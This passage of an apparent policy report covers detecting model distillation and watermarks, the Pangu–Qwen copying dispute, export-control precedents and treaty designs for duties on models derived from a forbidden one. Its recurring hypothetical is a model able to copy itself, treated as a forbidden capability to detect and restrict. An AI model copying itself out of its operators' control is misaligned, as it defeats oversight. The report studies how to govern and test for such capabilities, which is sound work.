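An inspector who can see only a suspect model's text output can estimate the probabilities from its responses. If the inspector cannot query the suspect model and has only text it generated, the evidence is weaker. One version of the test needed several hundred thousand fragments of text to produce consistently low p-values. Another worked with a few hundred fragments, but the researchers had to retrain copies of the original model on reshuffled data.

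### Detecting distillation

A student model trained on a teacher model's answers may not share the teacher's weights or the order of its training data. An inspector can still look for signs that the student learned from that particular teacher.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student with an earlier version of itself. They collect answers from several possible teachers and calculate the loss that each version of the student gives to them. The loss is lower when a model finds an answer more predictable. Each teacher's score is:

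Score = loss under the earlier version − loss under the student

Suppose the loss on one teacher's answers falls from 1.20 to 0.90, while the loss on another's falls from 1.10 to 1.00. Each teacher's score is the drop in loss, so the scores are 0.30 and 0.10, and the gap of 0.20 points to the first teacher. The researchers report distillation only if the gap is significantly larger than a threshold they set using other models, and only if two sets of questions point to the same teacher.

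Researchers distilled 24 student models from three teacher models and kept the 19 that outperformed the models they started from. When the researchers knew the true teacher was among four candidates, they picked it out for all 19. Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher was harder, and they detected 13 of the 19. All six misses were among the seven students of Llama-3.3-70B, which does not write out long reasoning.

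To measure false accusations, the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates. They wrongly accused another candidate in 5 of 19 cases when they set the threshold without other students of the same teacher, and in none when they used such students. An inspector with access to a newly forbidden model could reduce this risk by distilling a few students from it and using them to set the threshold.

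The method also failed when the researchers hid the teacher's reasoning. They could normally recognise students of DeepSeek-R1 using the teacher's full answers, but identified none using only its final answers. This is a serious problem for applying the method to commercial models whose customers see only a summary of the reasoning.

Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, also tested DeepSeek-R1 itself. OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top among the possible teachers. The researchers call such results preliminary, because a modern model may have several teachers that have also learned from one another. The ranking does not prove what American agencies have alleged about DeepSeek.

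In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) replace each word in an answer with its grammatical category, such as noun or verb, and count sequences of three to five categories. They then measure how close the student's patterns are to each candidate's, adjusting for candidates whose writing resembles that of all the others. This method requires neither the earlier version nor any probabilities.

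One test covered 12 public models that other groups had trained further after distillation from DeepSeek-R1. Given a fixed list of candidate teachers, the method picked R1 for all 12, and it did not pick R1 for the two models these students were built from. Because the list included the right teacher, the test does not measure how often an inspector would accuse the wrong one when the right one is missing.

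For that, the researchers used new students that had received no further training. They detected 18 of 19 trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When they removed the true teacher, there were no false accusations in either group. Zero errors in 19 cases is encouraging, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 15 percent. The students also came from only four base models and three teachers. Neither this method nor that of Rawat and colleagues has been shown to achieve the error rate of 1 in 100,000 that searching a whole download site would require.

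A negative result does not clear a firm either. Jang and colleagues found that further training on another model's answers can make the earlier teacher impossible to identify, and they recommend combining their method with independent evidence of where a model came from.

### Marks planted in advance

A developer can make detection easier by *watermarking* its model's answers. In a common method, a secret key and the preceding text determine which possible next fragments are "green", and the developer makes the model slightly more likely to choose those. If half the fragments are green, 400 fragments of ordinary text should contain about 200 green ones. A count of 240 is four standard deviations higher, and only about one in 30,000 ordinary texts would reach it by chance.

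A student trained on enough marked text may pick up the same preference. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), researchers used two marked teachers to write continuations of 40,000 passages, and trained a version of Llama-3-8B on each set. They detected the mark in 79.2 and 81.1 percent of the students' texts, compared with 1.4 and 1.3 percent of texts from students of unmarked teachers. These are rates for individual texts, and the experiment had too few students to establish how often the test would misclassify a model.

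Stronger marks usually make answers worse, because they push the teacher towards words it would not otherwise use. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and Robey, 2026) reduces this loss of quality by using a separate model to predict which words would leave the most detectable trace in a student. Xu and Robey report stronger detection with little decline in mathematics, dialogue and code, even when they did not know the student's architecture.

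Developers can also mark the weights. For instance, they can train a model to memorise a secret string, then test whether a suspected copy can reproduce it. This could help identify a fine-tuned copy, although fine-tuning often destroys watermarks in the parent model, according to earlier work that Kuditipudi and colleagues cite.

A mark shows that a student learned from marked text, but not how its developer obtained that text. The developer might have collected it from public websites without knowing its source. Marks also cannot help with answers the Brazilian firm collected before the Californian developer started using marks.

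### How the evidence survives later changes

The original's weights, its habits and its marks do not fade at the same rate.

| Evidence | Long further training | Merging | Pruning or a new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar weights | Usually survives | Should survive if the parents share an ancestor | Survives if enough of the original weights remain, but needs the more robust test |
| Similar answers | Weakens as behaviour changes | Depends on how much the other parent changes the answers | Depends on how much the answers change |
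| Traces of training order | Often survives, but may need many more queries | Can survive averaging of related models | Uncertain |
| Traces of a teacher's style | Can survive, but another teacher may replace it | Uncertain | Does not depend on a shared layout |
| Planted marks | May weaken or disappear | Uncertain | Can pass to a student with a different layout |

An inspector with full access would normally start with the weights, because they provide strong evidence that the owner cannot remove just by changing the model's style. If the weights show no relationship, the inspector still has to consider distillation.

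### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

A public dispute in 2025 shows how hard it is to judge a claim of descent without an agreed test. On 30 June, Huawei released the 72 billion weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model. On 4 July, an account called HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub alleging that the model had an "extraordinary correlation" with Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025).

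The paper compared the distributions of weights in the models' attention layers, which relate different parts of a text to one another. The correlation was 0.927, according to a TMTPost article by zhangxinyue (2025). HonestAGI also pointed to a notice in Huawei's published code that listed Alibaba's Qwen team as the copyright holder. The anonymous author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

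Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. It said that it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model, and that Pangu was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged referring to other open-source code but said it had followed the relevant standards. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy. The South China Morning Post's *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags* called the accusers whistle-blowers and disclosed that Alibaba owns the newspaper.

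A correlation of 0.927 is little evidence of descent until we know how often independently trained models score as high. Developers use similar designs and training methods, which could give unrelated models similarly distributed weights. Zhu and colleagues note that earlier researchers found the raw distance between two models' weights unreliable, because some related pairs were further apart than unrelated ones. The distance became useful only after Zhu and colleagues compared it with the distances expected by chance.

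The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code. But a company can use another company's code to train new weights from scratch, so Huawei's explanation is consistent with the notice.

Huawei's denial is not strong evidence either, since the company had an interest in making it. Both companies had published their weights, so an independent laboratory could have compared them using a test that had known error rates and was suited to different layouts. Huawei could also have shown an inspector its training logs and early versions of the model.

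### Keeping records from the start

Records can establish things that are difficult to work out from a finished model, such as which of two related models came first. One such record is a signed lineage statement, which identifies each model file by its *hash*, a short code calculated from the file that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one weight. The Singapore firm could sign a statement that gives the hash of the file it bought, the hash of the file it sells, and the training it did in between. Anyone who received the insurance model could then check that they had the same file and trace it to its parent.

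A signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but the statement may still be false. Like the supplier certificates used in export control, the statement depends on what the signer knows and is willing to disclose, so a firm could leave out a forbidden parent model.

Inspectors can use tests to check such records. Kuditipudi and colleagues found by accident that a widely used Pythia model had apparently been mislabelled. According to its documentation, its developers had trained it on the data with duplicates removed, but its probabilities matched the order of the data in the version with duplicates (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

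A developer could also fake a match by writing its training log after seeing the suspect model, sorting the passages by how well that model predicts them. To prevent this, the developer could deposit a hash of the log with an inspector before releasing the original model. The same precaution would work for watermark keys, since a dishonest accuser could otherwise try many keys until one appeared to match. A developer that does not want to reveal all its data could, as Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest, disclose the training order of only some of it, such as the Wikipedia articles.

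For distillation, the most useful records are often the teacher's API logs, which can show who collected answers, when, and through which accounts. The inspector still needs evidence, from the student model or the customer's files, that those answers were used to train the student. If the teacher's weights are public, there may be no logs, because a developer can run the teacher on its own computers.

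Where logs exist, they can greatly reduce false accusations. If they narrow 100,000 models to 20 suspects, a test with a 1 percent false positive rate will wrongly flag at most 0.2 models on average, rather than about 1,000.

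## How inherited obligations have held up in practice

Even after an inspector shows that a model descends from a forbidden one, its owner may not obey the rule. Companies have obeyed export controls on derived items, but they have also misread them for years and redesigned products to escape them. In one dispute, European governments ordered companies to ignore them.

### Seagate's drives for Huawei

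In August 2020, BIS extended the Huawei version of the foreign direct product rule to anything made in a plant if a major component of that plant was produced using listed American technology. Only three companies in the world could make hard disk drives. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters*, two of them soon announced that they had stopped selling to Huawei. The third, the American company Seagate, supplied Huawei with 7,420,496 foreign-made drives, worth about $1.1 billion, over the next 13 months without a licence.

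Seagate had considered only the last stage of manufacturing, but the rule covered every stage. Several machines it used earlier were direct products of listed American technology. One was a laser system that inspected the disks for pits and bumps, and others etched and coated parts of the recording heads. BIS had written in 2020 that listed equipment used in any production stage counts as essential, so the inspection system alone would have brought the drives under the EAR.

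Seagate argued that its drives were not the direct product of American equipment, according to a Reuters article cited in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Record Penalty Imposed for Export Violation*. Some confusion was understandable. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Imposes $300M Fine Largest Penalty Ever Against Seagate* (2023) notes that there was no clear guidance on when an item is a "direct product" and that it can be hard to tell whether a machine is a major component of a plant.

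But Seagate had also been warned in January 2021, when the supplier of its etching and coating machines wrote that drives made with them would need a licence if they were going to Huawei. Seagate kept shipping for another eight months. It had a strong commercial reason to continue, since its revenue from selling drives to Huawei had risen from less than $400 million in 2019 to about $600 million in 2020. Selling to Huawei became more profitable for Seagate with each competitor that obeyed the rule. The same could happen with a red line if most firms withdrew their derived models and left their customers to the firms that kept selling.

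In April 2023, Seagate admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $300 million. BIS (2023) estimated that the penalty was more than twice Seagate's net profit from the sales.

The case is fairly good evidence that the rule changed what Seagate's competitors did. The chipmakers Micron and STMicroelectronics also stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September 2020, four weeks after the rule took effect, and Broadcom told investors that it had to suspend sales until it obtained licences. But these companies all had large American businesses or depended on American equipment, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a firm that needs nothing from the United States would act. Penalties also cannot show how many companies comply, because BIS publishes only the violations it finds.

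### Bosch's unheeded warnings

Bosch misread the same rule for four years. BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) describes sales of about $72.4 million in sensors and automotive software to Huawei between September 2020 and September 2024. All of these products were EAR99, the classification that also covers ordinary goods such as pencils.

Nine of the eleven sensor models contained parts that Bosch had made with another company's epitaxy machines, which deposit thin layers of silicon. The other two contained a chip from a contract manufacturer. BIS treated that manufacturer's work as part of Bosch's own production process, so the manufacturer's equipment brought those two models under the EAR. The software was covered because Bosch used a certain type of microcontroller to test each new release. A developer could breach a similarly worded red line if a contractor it paid to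 check its model used a forbidden model to do so.

The trouble began on 25 August 2020, when a compliance employee in Germany emailed managers that the rule did not affect sensors with less than 25 percent American content, as long as that content was not on a list of specified entries. The employee had applied the de minimis threshold to the direct product rule, which has no such threshold. Other employees wrongly concluded that the rule covered physical goods but not software.

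Suppliers tried to correct the mistake. In September 2020, a company that assembled and tested chips for Bosch wrote that Bosch should assume it needed a licence to send Huawei anything processed on the supplier's equipment. Bosch's reply did not address the point, and when the supplier explained it again, nobody followed up.

In February 2021, a maker of epitaxy machines asked a Bosch factory to certify that it would not use the machines to make parts for companies such as Huawei. A compliance employee gave the factory the right advice, but an executive sent it an old email, and the staff signed the certificate. Employees signed several more certificates for two other suppliers because they did not realise that "footnote 1" included Huawei.

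These certificates worked as intended until the stage where Bosch staff had to understand them. Bosch had more than 400,000 employees, but for most of this period only one person on its American compliance team worked mainly on US export controls. Lineage statements for AI models could fail in the same way, especially at small firms where nobody understands them.

Lack of expertise was probably not the only cause. When an American colleague asked for details of the production equipment, the executive replied that the team was too busy dealing with a chip shortage. Bosch accepted BIS's account in a settlement, so no court has tested it.

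One episode suggests that enforcement influences other companies. In June 2023, a potential supplier told Bosch, citing the direct product rule and Seagate's penalty, that Bosch would need authorisation to sell Huawei any product containing the supplier's parts. The supplier risked losing a new customer by saying so, and Bosch's subsidiary did decide that the supplier was unsuitable.

BIS fined Bosch about $36 million. Bosch had reported the violations itself, and the US Justice Department declined to prosecute, as Miller & Chevalier note. Penalties in recent cases vary widely relative to the value of the goods.

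| Case | Value of the goods | Penalty | Penalty as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | $1,105 million | $300 million | 27% |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | About $126 million | About $252 million | 200% |
| Bosch, 2026 | $72 million | $36 million | 50% |

A penalty of twice the profit deters a company that cares only about money if it thinks it has more than a 50 percent chance of being caught. If a sale earned $10 million and the penalty was $20 million, a 30 percent chance of being caught would mean an expected penalty of only $6 million. Companies also risk damage to their reputation and being cut off from American technology by BIS. For many, losing that technology is probably a more serious threat than the fine, and a group of states enforcing a red line would need a comparable threat.

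### What happened to Huawei's supply

The rule quickly made components scarce. By January 2021, Seagate's staff wrote that Huawei was close to having to stop a production line for lack of drives, even though Seagate was still selling to it. BIS reviewed licence applications case by case for items that supported telecommunications below the 5G level, so the shortage was never meant to be total.

Huawei later found other sources for some of its most important chips. In August 2023, it began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced processor made in China by SMIC. By 2025, it was training its Pangu models on its own Ascend chips.

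It is hard to know how much of this the rule caused. China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2020, and SMIC relied on foreign machines that it had already bought. The restrictions probably gave Huawei and its Chinese suppliers a stronger reason to work together. A red line that covered only descendants of a forbidden model could have a similar effect if a developer that lost access to that model trained its own from scratch, which the rule would not cover.

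### Satellites without American parts

Companies can also avoid inherited controls by removing whatever triggers them. In 1999, the United States moved commercial communications satellites onto the munitions list. The see-through rule then applied to European satellites with listed American parts, even when their owners sent them abroad only for launch. In practice, this ruled out Chinese rockets, which were often cheaper.

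The French manufacturer Alcatel responded with a version of its Spacebus satellite that it marketed as "ITAR-free". Chinese rockets launched several of these satellites, including Chinasat 6B in 2007. This is clear evidence of design-out, because the absence of controlled American parts was the product's selling point.

The wider effect on the American industry is disputed. American manufacturers lost market share after 1999, and their trade groups blamed the munitions list. But demand for satellites also fell after the telecommunications boom ended around 2001, and European manufacturers, with government support, had become stronger competitors. Operators ordered only a few dozen large satellites a year, so a handful of contracts could shift market share considerably. The timing fits the industry's explanation but does not show how much of the loss the new rules caused.

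Designing out American parts was also harder than it looked. In 2013, Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, said that American suppliers had wrongly described some components as free of ITAR controls. The following year, the United States moved most commercial satellites back to the EAR.

A red line could have the same unwanted effect on lawful models from participating states, but the satellite case cannot show how large that effect would be.

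### The 1982 pipeline dispute

In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan restricted American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982, he extended the restrictions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to equipment that foreign companies made with American technology, even under existing contracts.

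One affected company was Alsthom-Atlantique, a French firm that made turbine rotors from General Electric's designs. Its rotors were in much the same position as the Malaysian company's K7 chip.

The European Community protested formally that August. It argued that goods and technology have no nationality, and that a state does not gain jurisdiction over people abroad just because they hold goods or technology that originated there. It also objected to the United States relying on contracts in which European companies had promised to follow American export rules.

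European governments then told companies to disregard the restrictions. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors, and Britain prohibited several companies from complying with the American rules. The United States denied American exports to companies that delivered. Reagan lifted the restrictions in November 1982, less than five months after extending them.

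A Dutch court also had to decide whether to apply the American rules. Sensor Nederland, an American-owned company, had agreed to sell a French buyer 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground. The geophones were going to the Soviet Union, and Sensor refused to deliver them because of the rules. In September 1982, the president of the District Court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver them. He reasoned that a company incorporated in the Netherlands was Dutch, whoever owned it, and that the sale had no direct and unlawful effect in the United States.

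The Sensor judgment is a weaker precedent against control by derivation than the Community's protest is, although it is sometimes cited against all extraterritorial export controls. The United States claimed jurisdiction over Sensor because of who owned the company, so the court did not have to decide whether American technology in a product could give the United States jurisdiction.

The dispute shows that companies may ignore an inherited obligation when their own government orders them to. The legal argument may not have been what motivated those governments, since they also wanted the gas and the manufacturing jobs. Europe's response to the Huawei rule was much milder, although the rule had a similar legal basis. Bosch accepted a penalty for products it had made in Germany, and no European government appears to have ordered its companies to keep supplying Huawei.

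A treaty would remove most of this objection among its parties, since Brazil could hardly object to a rule on derived models that it had accepted. But if Chile had not joined, it could make the same argument the European Community made in 1982.

### China's rare earth rules

China has since adopted the American approach for its own exports. On 9 October 2025, its Ministry of Commerce extended its export controls to some products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and electronics. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes the new rules as the Chinese version of the de minimis and foreign direct product rules.

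*Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (MOFCOM, 2025) would require a foreign company to get a Chinese permit to export certain magnets, and parts containing them, between countries outside China if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the item's value. The same rule would apply to sputtering targets, which manufacturers use to coat chips with thin films. The general American threshold is 25 percent.

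Suppose a Japanese magnet worth $20 contains $4 of Chinese dysprosium. A Mexican company puts it in a motor worth $400, and a Canadian company puts the motor in a machine worth $30,000.

| Item | Value | Share of Chinese rare earths | Above 0.1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | $20 | 20% | Yes |
| Motor | $400 | 1% | Yes |
| Finished machine | $30,000 | 0.013% | No |

In this example, the obligation would pass from the magnet to the motor and end with the machine. MOFCOM set no limit on the number of steps and adopted nothing like BIS's second incorporation principle, under which the dysprosium would stop counting once a finished motor went into another product. Each supplier would have to give the next company a declaration with the percentage and an instruction to pass on the same conditions. Though short, the notice is inconsistent about its threshold, since it applies to items with a share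 of "0.1% or more" but its model declaration refers to items with "more than 0.1%".

A second clause covers items made abroad with particular technology, such as methods for refining rare earths or making magnets. Translations differ on its scope. In the English version published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the item must also use Chinese rare earths. Squire Patton Boggs' *China Expands Export Control on Rare Earth Minerals and More* mentions only Chinese technology, and White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* states that the origin of the rare earths does not matter. On the law firms' reading, the clause could cover a magnet made in Australia from Australian ore using Chinese methods. Even before examining their supply chains, foreign companies could therefore have disagreed about whether the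 rules applied to them.

MOFCOM would in principle have refused permits for military users. It would have decided case by case on exports for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses.

The clauses on foreign-made products were due to take effect on 1 December 2025, but China suspended the notice in November after Presidents Xi and Trump met in South Korea. There is therefore no evidence about whether foreign companies would have obeyed or could have traced inputs worth only 0.1 percent of a product's value.

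The suspension was due to end in November 2026. On 9 November, China extended it to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). UDN's *川習APEC峰會鋪路 中國延長暫停稀土等出口管制2個月* (2026) reported that the extension covered Notice 61 and a companion notice on rare earth technology. Other Chinese controls on rare earths remain in force, including licence requirements from April 2025.

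Two weeks later, China also extended its suspension of a ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, until 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the general licence requirements still apply, and so does a separate ban on exports for American military use. The wider trade truce is due to expire on 10 January. In late November the two governments were still negotiating, and Washington was planning a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

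MOFCOM issued Notice 61 nine days after BIS published its 50 percent ownership rule, and the two governments suspended both measures in the same month and until the same date. The timing suggests the rare earth rules were partly a bargaining tool, although the negotiations also covered tariffs and other disputes. If states used an AI red line in the same way, developers would have little reason to invest in tracing their models, because the next trade deal might remove the obligation.

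### Obligations in model licences

Developers who publish model weights have tried to attach conditions to derived models through licences. When Google released its first Gemma models in February 2024, its terms defined derivatives to include modified versions of Gemma, works based on it, and any model made to perform similarly by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights or outputs. This expressly covered models trained on synthetic data that Gemma had produced, although the data itself did not count as a derivative. Anyone who distributed a derivative had to pass on Google's use restrictions.

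If the Californian original had come with these terms, they would probably have covered both the insurance model and the Brazilian model. But the part on outputs applied only if the transfer was meant to make the new model perform similarly to the original. A firm that used a few thousand answers to teach its own model a better writing style could argue that it had not created a derivative. This limit would suit a prohibition on self-copying poorly, because a student model could acquire a dangerous ability that its developer never intended to transfer.

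Meta's licences for Llama 2 in 2023 and Llama 3 in April 2024 prohibited people from using the models' outputs to improve other large language models. The licence for Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, allowed this but required anyone who distributed a model trained on Llama 3.1's outputs to begin the new model's name with "Llama". Meta kept this condition for Llama 4 in April 2025. When developers follow it, anyone who sees a student model's name can tell that it derives from Llama.

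In January 2025, DeepSeek published two distilled versions of R1, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Both names put "Llama" near the end, although the licences of the Llama models they were built on required it at the beginning. DeepSeek acknowledged those licences in its documentation, so it was not hiding the connection, but a well-known developer still did not follow the wording of a simple condition. Two models are too few to show how common this is, and misplacing "Llama" in a name is a much smaller departure than removing a restriction on use.

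A restriction can easily be lost altogether. Suppose someone in Singapore fine-tunes a model whose licence prohibits certain uses, then uploads the result under a licence label without those restrictions. Later developers may rely on that label in good faith. To enforce the restrictions, the original owner would have to find these models and bring a claim under contract or copyright law. The later developers may never have agreed to the contract, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. BIS did not need a contract with Bosch to penalise it for the sensors, and a state enforcing a red line through its own law would not need one with the developers of derived models.

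## What a red line could pass on to a derived model

A state does not need a contract to impose a duty on the owner of a derived model, but it first has to decide what the duty is. Export law is only a partial guide, because it controls items for a different reason.

In export law, an item's descent is part of the reason for controlling it. BIS can decide whether the K7 chip is subject to the EAR by looking at what the chip is, how the Malaysian company made it and where it is going. BIS does not have to show that the chip itself is dangerous, and the sale is lawful if the company gets a licence. A red line on self-copying forbids an ability, so a model's descent is only evidence that it may have that ability. If the Brazilian student model cannot copy itself, the red line does not prohibit it, whatever its developer used to train it.

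Mistakes therefore do more harm under a red line. An exporter whose harmless product falls under the EAR often needs no licence, and can apply for one if it does. A prohibition has no licences, so a firm whose harmless model falls under it loses the model. A red line can also apply earlier than an export control. A firm may already be in breach if it merely keeps a self-copying model on its computers, whereas a company that keeps its K7 chips in a warehouse is not exporting anything.

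### Red lines on capability and on use

Descent matters only if a model can pass on what the states have forbidden. If a government gives the Californian model nuclear launch authority, the insurance model in Singapore does not inherit that authority. But if the Californian model can copy itself, the insurance model may be able to as well, because fine-tuning often leaves abilities in place. Trained behaviours such as refusals carry over less reliably, so the case for inheritance is strongest for red lines on capability.

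Even a capability depends partly on a model's surroundings. The insurance model might be able to write the commands to copy itself but have no way to run them on the firm's computers. A treaty would have to specify which tools a model gets during a test. Otherwise, two laboratories could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

States can sometimes rewrite a limit on how models are used as a limit on the models themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that a restriction on military models might be expressed as a limit on training data, such as weapons data, but warns that small models may be enough for narrow military purposes. A model's descent would matter under such a rule, because a model fine-tuned from one trained on weapons data would start with what the earlier model had learned.

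*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar rule for capabilities. Countries would agree on what dangerous knowledge models should not have, and developers would filter it out of their training data. Filtering would be moderately easy, but checking that other countries had done it would be harder and might involve re-running part of the training.

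### Four designs and one breach

States could give four different legal effects to the fact that one model is derived from another. The designs below are hypothetical and meant for comparison. None comes from a treaty or a published proposal, although existing laws and proposals contain parts of them.

An *inherited ban* forbids every model derived from a forbidden model. Under *presumed breach*, a derived model is treated as forbidden until its owner shows that it lacks the forbidden ability. Under a *duty to test*, the owner can keep using the model but must test it by a deadline and report the result. Under *separate judgment*, a regulator judges each model on what it can do, regardless of which model it was derived from.

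Suppose inspectors establish on 1 March that the Californian original can copy itself. Proper tests of the two derived models would take until 1 May and would show that the insurance model can also copy itself but the Brazilian model cannot.

| Design | On 1 March | By 1 May |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited ban | Both firms must withdraw their models | The Brazilian firm has permanently lost a harmless model |
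| Presumed breach | Both firms must suspend their models | The Brazilian model returns and the insurance model stays withdrawn |
| Duty to test | Both models stay in use | The Singapore firm withdraws its model, after two more months of use |
| Separate judgment | Nothing changes | The insurance model stays in use unless a regulator has decided to test it |

The duty to test is closest to the usual structure of the foreign direct product rule. Under that rule, a connection to American technology helps to bring an item within BIS's jurisdiction, and further conditions decide whether the seller needs a licence. Descent would likewise bring a model within the regulator's jurisdiction, and the test result would decide whether the prohibition applied. Testing a model would be harder than checking these conditions, because BIS can often learn an item's type, buyer and destination from documents,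 while finding out whether a model can copy itself takes an experiment.

Presuming that a derived model breaches the red line resembles the nuclear suppliers' old presumption about copied plants, except that an owner could rebut the presumption of breach. Judging the derived model separately works like the Commerce Control List entries that depend on performance. An inherited ban has no match in the direct product rule.

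### Who has to prove what

The designs also differ in who bears the burden when the facts are uncertain. Under an inherited ban, the owner can dispute the model's lineage but gains nothing by proving that the model is harmless. Under presumed breach, the owner can rely on that proof but has to provide it. Under a duty to test, the owner has to look for the ability, but if the results are unclear, the regulator still has to prove a breach. Under separate judgment, the regulator has to both look for the ability and prove a breach.

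Nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability, because a better test might still find it. How far a passed test can be trusted depends on how likely the model was to have the ability in the first place, and the model it was derived from is useful evidence of that.

Suppose 80 of every 100 fine-tuned versions of a forbidden model keep the ability to copy themselves, but only 10 of every 100 models distilled from it acquire that ability. Suppose also that a test detects the ability in 90 percent of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm.

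| | 100 fine-tuned versions | 100 students |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the ability | 80 | 10 |
| Models that fail the test | 72 | 9 |
| Models that pass | 28 | 91 |
| Models that pass but have the ability | 8 | 1 |
| Share of passing models with the ability | 29% | 1% |

Passing the test is fairly good evidence that a student can't copy itself, but nearly a third of the fine-tuned models that pass still could. An inherited ban would stop them all, but it would also stop 20 harmless fine-tuned models and 90 harmless students. Given figures like these, states could reasonably presume a breach where a model contains the original's weights and impose a duty to test where a student started from unrelated weights. They could also require more thorough testing of fine-tuned models. Repeating the same test would help less because it would probably miss the same models again.

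*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses a presumption differently. It contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from building AI capable enough to destroy humanity. The paper is by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers such AI likely to cause human extinction. Under the draft, anyone who trains a model beyond the agreed limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to be trying to create superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a developer intended. The presumption depends on the amount of computation, so a derived model would trigger it only if its own training exceeded a limit.

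### The loophole argument

The main argument for putting duties on derived models is that developers could otherwise avoid the rules on original models by deriving new ones from them. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) make this argument in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* about laws that apply above a certain amount of training computation. Their main examples are the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

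They describe a developer that trains a model above the threshold but never releases it. The developer distils this teacher into a smaller student, whose own training stays below the threshold, and sells the student. The student may have much of the teacher's ability without being subject to the legal duties that apply above the threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two possible remedies. A regulator could apply the same duties to any student whose teacher was above the threshold, however small the student. Or it could lower the threshold about tenfold for distilled models, because they estimate that distillation can cut the computation needed by up to about a factor of ten.

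The two rules could treat the Brazilian model differently. If the Californian original was above the EU threshold, the rule based on the teacher would cover the Brazilian model. But if the Brazilian firm used 7.2 × 10^23 operations in total, as in the earlier example, the model would fall just below a reduced threshold of 10^24. The tenfold figure is also uncertain. In the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, one set of students matched models trained without a teacher while using 60 percent less computation, a 2.5-fold saving. Another student used one-fiftieth of the computation its teacher used.

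Under one published rule based on the teacher model, a student model inherits duties through distillation but is not banned. Under the AI Act, these duties would include evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents, which is much closer to the duty to test than to an inherited ban.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have defined a "covered model derivative" to include unmodified copies of a large model, copies with limited fine-tuning, copies modified in other ways and copies combined with other software. Pistillo and Villalobos think this definition might have covered distillation. That seems doubtful for a student model like the Brazilian one, because every part of the definition requires a copy of the original model.

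### Duties on downstream developers

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Williams, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, consider the same problem from the side of the firms that modify models. They call these firms downstream developers and the makers of the original models upstream developers.

They see several advantages in regulating downstream developers directly. A regulator could act against a dangerous modification without relying on the upstream developer. Rules that applied only upstream would also be easy to avoid, since a company restricted from training on certain data could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on it. Under direct regulation, well-meaning firms would also know what the law required of them.

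The objections are mostly practical. There are many downstream developers, and their number is growing quickly. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of the year. Small firms would find the duties most expensive, and some might leave the market or ignore the law. There might not be enough qualified people to assess so many models. A firm that can modify a model only through the internet may be unable to find or fix a problem in it.

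Williams and colleagues conclude that governments should start with voluntary guidance and make upstream developers plan for modifications. They would add downstream duties only if harm continued, and they note that verified cases of harm from modified models were "surprisingly scarce" in early 2025.

They also sketch possible duties for downstream developers. These would apply only if the law already regulated the original model and the developer either knowingly and significantly altered its safeguards or had other reason to believe that the modification could have created an unacceptable risk. The developer would then have to register the model and show either that the changes had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the risk.

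This scheme would need a change before it could support a red line, because it is based on the assumption that the original was acceptably safe, and its test is whether the modification made the model worse. The Singapore firm changed no safeguards and had no reason to expect trouble from training on insurance claims. But once inspectors find that the original can copy itself, showing that the training made little difference no longer helps the firm, because it suggests that the insurance model can copy itself too. A treaty could solve this by treating the finding as a reason to believe that every derived model may be dangerous. The treaty would also have to mention distillation separately.

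### Four hard cases

None of the four designs handles every case well.

| Design | Harmless student of a dangerous teacher | Dangerous model with no forbidden ancestor | Developer who did not know the lineage | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
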